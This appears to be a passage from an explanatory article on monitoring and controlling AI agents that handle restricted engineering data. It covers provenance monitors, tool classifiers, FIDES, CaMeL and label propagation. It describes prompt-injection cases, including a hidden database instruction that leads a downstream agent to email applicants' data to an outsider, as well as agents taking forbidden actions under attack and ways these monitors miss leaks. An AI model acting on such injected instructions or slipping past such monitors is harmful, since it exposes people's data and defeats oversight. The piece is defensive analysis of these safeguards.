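| An engineer traces the sensor model | Sees an ordinary file name and a CUI marking | The drawing comes from the sensor model |
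| The agent copies twelve files to staging | Passes, because the same people can open both folders | The copy inherits the sensor model |
| The agent compresses the files | Sees one ordinary package | The package inherits the sources of all twelve |
| The agent requests the upload | Passes, because the shop and the portal are approved | Violation: the sensor model may not go to the shop |

If the monitor checks each file separately, the other eleven drawings can still go out.

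The real case is harder because the engineer traced the model two years ago, perhaps before the contractor had a tracker, and a drawing with no recorded sources looks just like one drawn from scratch. The contractor could treat every file older than the tracker as unknown, but then a person would probably have to review all twelve drawings the first time.

A tracker that follows only agents would also miss an engineer who later traces a model. Even a tracker on her own computer might miss the copying if she opens the model on one screen and redraws it on another.

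### What the monitor caught

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 requests that broke a user's restrictions and 120 similar ones that didn't. It flagged 107 of the violations (89.2%), returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. It also wrongly flagged five of the harmless requests and returned "unknown" for two.

The monitor caught 95% of the violations visible in the request itself and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps, as the drawing package does. In the user study, participants with the best prompt refused 72.5% of requests of the second type, though the two tests used different sets of cases.

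The researchers then used the monitor as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. An agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, carried out forbidden actions in 43.3% of 120 runs under attack without the gate and 5.0% with it. For an agent based on another small model, Qwen3-8B, the number of such runs fell from 58 to 7. With the gate, each agent completed four fewer of the 120 harmless tasks.

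Without the links between files, the monitor caught only 60% of the violations that depended on earlier steps. When the researchers hid some events from the monitor, it caught 64%. In that case, the gate still kept forbidden actions to 8 of 120 runs because it blocked unknowns, but the agent completed 76.7% of its harmless tasks, compared with 83.3% when the monitor had the full record.

The gate compares well with human review on cost. It would have stopped 113 of the 120 violations and 7 of the 120 harmless requests. With the same invented costs as before ($500,000 for a bad transfer and $200 for a wrong refusal), it breaks even when about 1 in 40,000 transfers is bad, compared with 1 in 13,000 for human review. Each check takes about 24 milliseconds, so the running cost is close to zero, though building the tracker and labeling the sources could be expensive. At 500 transfers a day, the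 gate would also hold about 29 harmless ones, which somebody would have to sort through.

These results probably overstate how well the monitor works. The 120 violations were scripted variants of only 24 templates, and in the main test the tracker could observe every event. A contractor's drawing store, with its old files and several design programs, is much messier. When Hossain and colleagues tried attacks adapted to the monitor, it caught 75% of the violations that depended on earlier steps.

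### Classifying tools instead of files

Software can enforce some restrictions without knowing a file's history. To enforce "never publish anything", it only has to recognize which tools publish. Yan built a classifier for this, separate from the user study. A language model reads each tool's name, description and list of inputs, then labels what the tool can do.

Under simulated "never" rules, the classifier let through 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Passing low-confidence cases to a person changed these figures to 11% and 7%. This helped little because the classifier was usually confident even when it was wrong. When Yan ran it ten times on each of ten difficult tools, five of the tools got different action labels across runs.

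Yan deliberately included many ambiguous tools, so the error rate on ordinary ones may be lower. But the test had no tools with misleading descriptions, which an attacker might well write. Yan doesn't consider the classifier reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

A drawing agent might need a dozen tools, which a person could label by hand in an afternoon, but the labels would need updating as the tools change. MeriTalk reports an example from Brandon Dixon, co-founder of the security company Ent. A hospitality company had approved WhatsApp, which then added an AI assistant that the company had not approved. Human resources staff later uploaded sensitive records through the app.

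The larger problem for a contractor is that the classifier examines only the tool, so it would give the portal's upload tool the same label whether the package held eleven drawings or twelve.

### Labels that follow the data

Ordinary access controls limit who may open a file, but they don't track its contents into a new one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes information-flow control as the part of access control that governs how data spreads and leaves a system. Information-flow control labels data and checks the labels whenever the agent tries to act.

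*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that attaches two labels to data. One label lists who may read the data. When an agent combines two files, only those on both lists may read the result. For example, if the contractor and the shop may read a bracket drawing but only the contractor may read the sensor model, then only the contractor may read a file built from both. The other label records whether the data is trusted, and anything that includes untrusted text is labeled untrusted.

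FIDES allows a transfer only if every recipient is on the list of people allowed to read the data. It can also require that no untrusted text influenced the decision to act. Under that rule, an agent that had read a supplier's email could do very little afterward. FIDES therefore stores the email under a variable name and shows the agent's main model only the name. A separate model with no tools can read the email and return an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no.

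If the labels are right, FIDES guarantees that restricted data doesn't flow directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it. But it doesn't prevent people from inferring restricted information from what the agent does. For example, if the agent sends the shop an ordinary bracket file only when the sensor passes a weight test, the shop can infer the test result from whether the file arrives.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. With its rules switched on, FIDES stopped every prompt injection, whereas 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent without rules. But when nobody was attacking, FIDES completed only 50% of tasks, averaged across the four groups, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent. Imposing the rules on the ordinary agent cut its completion rate to 42%, so the hiding technique recovered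 only part of the loss.

Those figures come from GPT-4o, now an old model. With o1, a stronger model of the time, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the same rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

Costa and colleagues assume that data already has labels or that software can infer them. If software inferred the twelfth drawing's label from its CUI marking and folder, the label would list the shop as a permitted reader, and FIDES would allow the transfer.

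### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates an agent's plan from the material the agent reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as using two models. One sees the user's request but no outside documents, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The other, which has no tools, reads the documents and supplies values to the program. Text in a supplier's quotation can affect which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add a step. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and can block a tool call that breaks a rule about the data.

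In the drawing example, a hidden instruction couldn't add a step that opens the sensor folder. But in the original case nothing is wrong with the plan, so only a rule about the data could stop the twelfth drawing, and that rule would again depend on a correct label.

A plan written in advance works badly when something unexpected happens. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which a coordinating agent divides professional tasks among four specialists. Putting every agent under CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes a competing defense, found CaMeL significantly slower than simpler filters.

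CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents pass work to one another. In one test, three CaMeL agents had to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction, which ended up in the summary. The coordinating agent included the summary in its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

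Peters-Gill and colleagues developed multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In 949 attacked tasks for each model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and never with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower with multi-CaMeL than with ordinary CaMeL.

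Shumailov also co-wrote this paper, so it isn't a fully independent assessment of CaMeL. Because the tests used no rules about data, they measured resistance to hijacking and not whether the software could recognize a restricted drawing.

### When harmless files become restricted

Labels accumulate as new files inherit them from their sources. Suppose one file in 100 is restricted and each new report draws on 20 files chosen at random. About 18% of the reports will be restricted (1 − 0.99²⁰). If each summary then draws on 20 of those reports, about 98% of the summaries will be restricted, although most contain nothing sensitive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case "label explosion", in which every piece of data has every label and the labels become useless.

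An agent's memory makes this worse. If the agent opens the sensor model to answer a question, a cautious system will treat everything the agent writes for the rest of the session as sensor data, including an email to the shop about a delivery date.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated how labels spread among groups of agents, without using live agents, and measured the share of tool calls that involved a sensitive label. Labels spread less when agents could pass data directly to each other, because fewer agents handled it on the way. When 4 of a task's 20 calls were sensitive, the share was about five percentage points higher if everything went through a central coordinator than if agents had direct links.

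Using more agents also helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. A contractor could have one agent work on sensor files and another on bracket files. But more agents and direct links mean more connections to monitor, and no arrangement in the simulation kept labels from spreading to other work. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

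Another option is to keep only the labels of messages that influenced the model's answer. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies those messages and generates the answer again from them alone. The new answer needs only their labels because the model received no other messages. In the delivery example, the email would no longer inherit the sensor label if the model could write it from the order record alone.

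### Who may remove a label

A contractor can correct a label that its own tracker added. Somebody who knows the pod could confirm that the delivery email contains no sensor data, and the software could then release the email to that shop. If the label is a government marking, the contractor can only ask for a change. Under the CUI regulation, 32 CFR part 2002, the agency that designated the information decides when it no longer needs protection.

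If too many files pick up labels, the person who removes the labels will have the same workload problem as the approvers. Her one advantage is that the software can show her which source caused the hold.

Several 2026 designs are meant to automate part of this decision. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) gives a checking program all the source records behind an outgoing message. The program compares them with the message, so it can detect a paraphrase or a partly deleted record that a scan of the message alone might miss. *SafeFlow* (2026) releases data only when a fixed set of conditions is met. A language model can point to supporting evidence, but its explanation can't authorize the release.

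Costa and colleagues suggest letting restricted data out in a narrow form, such as a yes or no. One such answer reveals little, but the answers to ten well-chosen questions can identify a dimension from 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible values. A contractor that allowed this would have to limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers.

### Tools that remove labels

The Internet Security Alliance warns that some agent tools strip classification tags from files before processing them. It doesn't say how often this happens. For example, a program that extracts text from a drawing may leave the tag behind, and the agent then saves the text as a new, unmarked file.

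A lineage record stored outside the file survives when a program turns a drawing into untagged text. The tracker logs that the program read the drawing and wrote the text, so the text inherits the drawing's sources. This fails when the program runs on an outside service that the tracker can't observe. *APPA* (2026) handles tools without labels by assigning a label to their data, within a limit that the operator sets beforehand. A contractor could also treat all unlabeled output as restricted, which is safer but makes labels accumulate faster.

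The Internet Security Alliance points out that text pasted into a prompt has no label either. FIDES treats a user's messages as public by default, so if an engineer pasted the sensor's dimensions into her request, the system would let the agent send them to anyone. The contractor can change the default to "company only", but would then need a way to release ordinary requests.

A human reviewer would judge an unlabeled file better than software only if she recognized its contents, as a sensor engineer might. A complete record of the file's lineage is more dependable because it works no matter who is on duty.

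### Conclusions more sensitive than their sources

Correct labels can also be too weak when data is combined. In a hypothetical case from Broadcom's Garrett Lee, an AI system combines maintenance, supply, readiness and deployment data to assess which military units are most likely to have readiness problems.

Suppose a logistics contractor is allowed to read all four sources. FIDES would let the assessment be sent to the contractor, because anyone on the reader list for every source is also on the list for the result. The combined label is as strict as the source labels require, but it can't reflect a danger that arises only from combining the sources.

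The government or the contractor can add rules for particular combinations, such as requiring a person to review anything built from both readiness and deployment data. Lineage tracking makes such a rule enforceable because the record lists the sources. But somebody has to identify each combination in advance. Four data sets can be combined in 11 ways, and 20 in more than a million. A person could realistically review the 190 possible pairs among those 20, but would miss any danger that arises only when three or more sources are combined.

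A human reviewer would probably do better than a lineage check here, as long as the conclusion is written down. A list of the units most likely to have problems looks sensitive to anyone who knows military logistics, whatever its sources. The approval experiments didn't test conclusions of this kind, so this comparison is a judgment rather than a measured result.

The reviewer loses this advantage if the four data sets go out in separate packages, as with the individually harmless packages that together reveal the sensor's size and weight. Software could apply the combination rule to everything a recipient already has and hold any package that would complete a listed combination.
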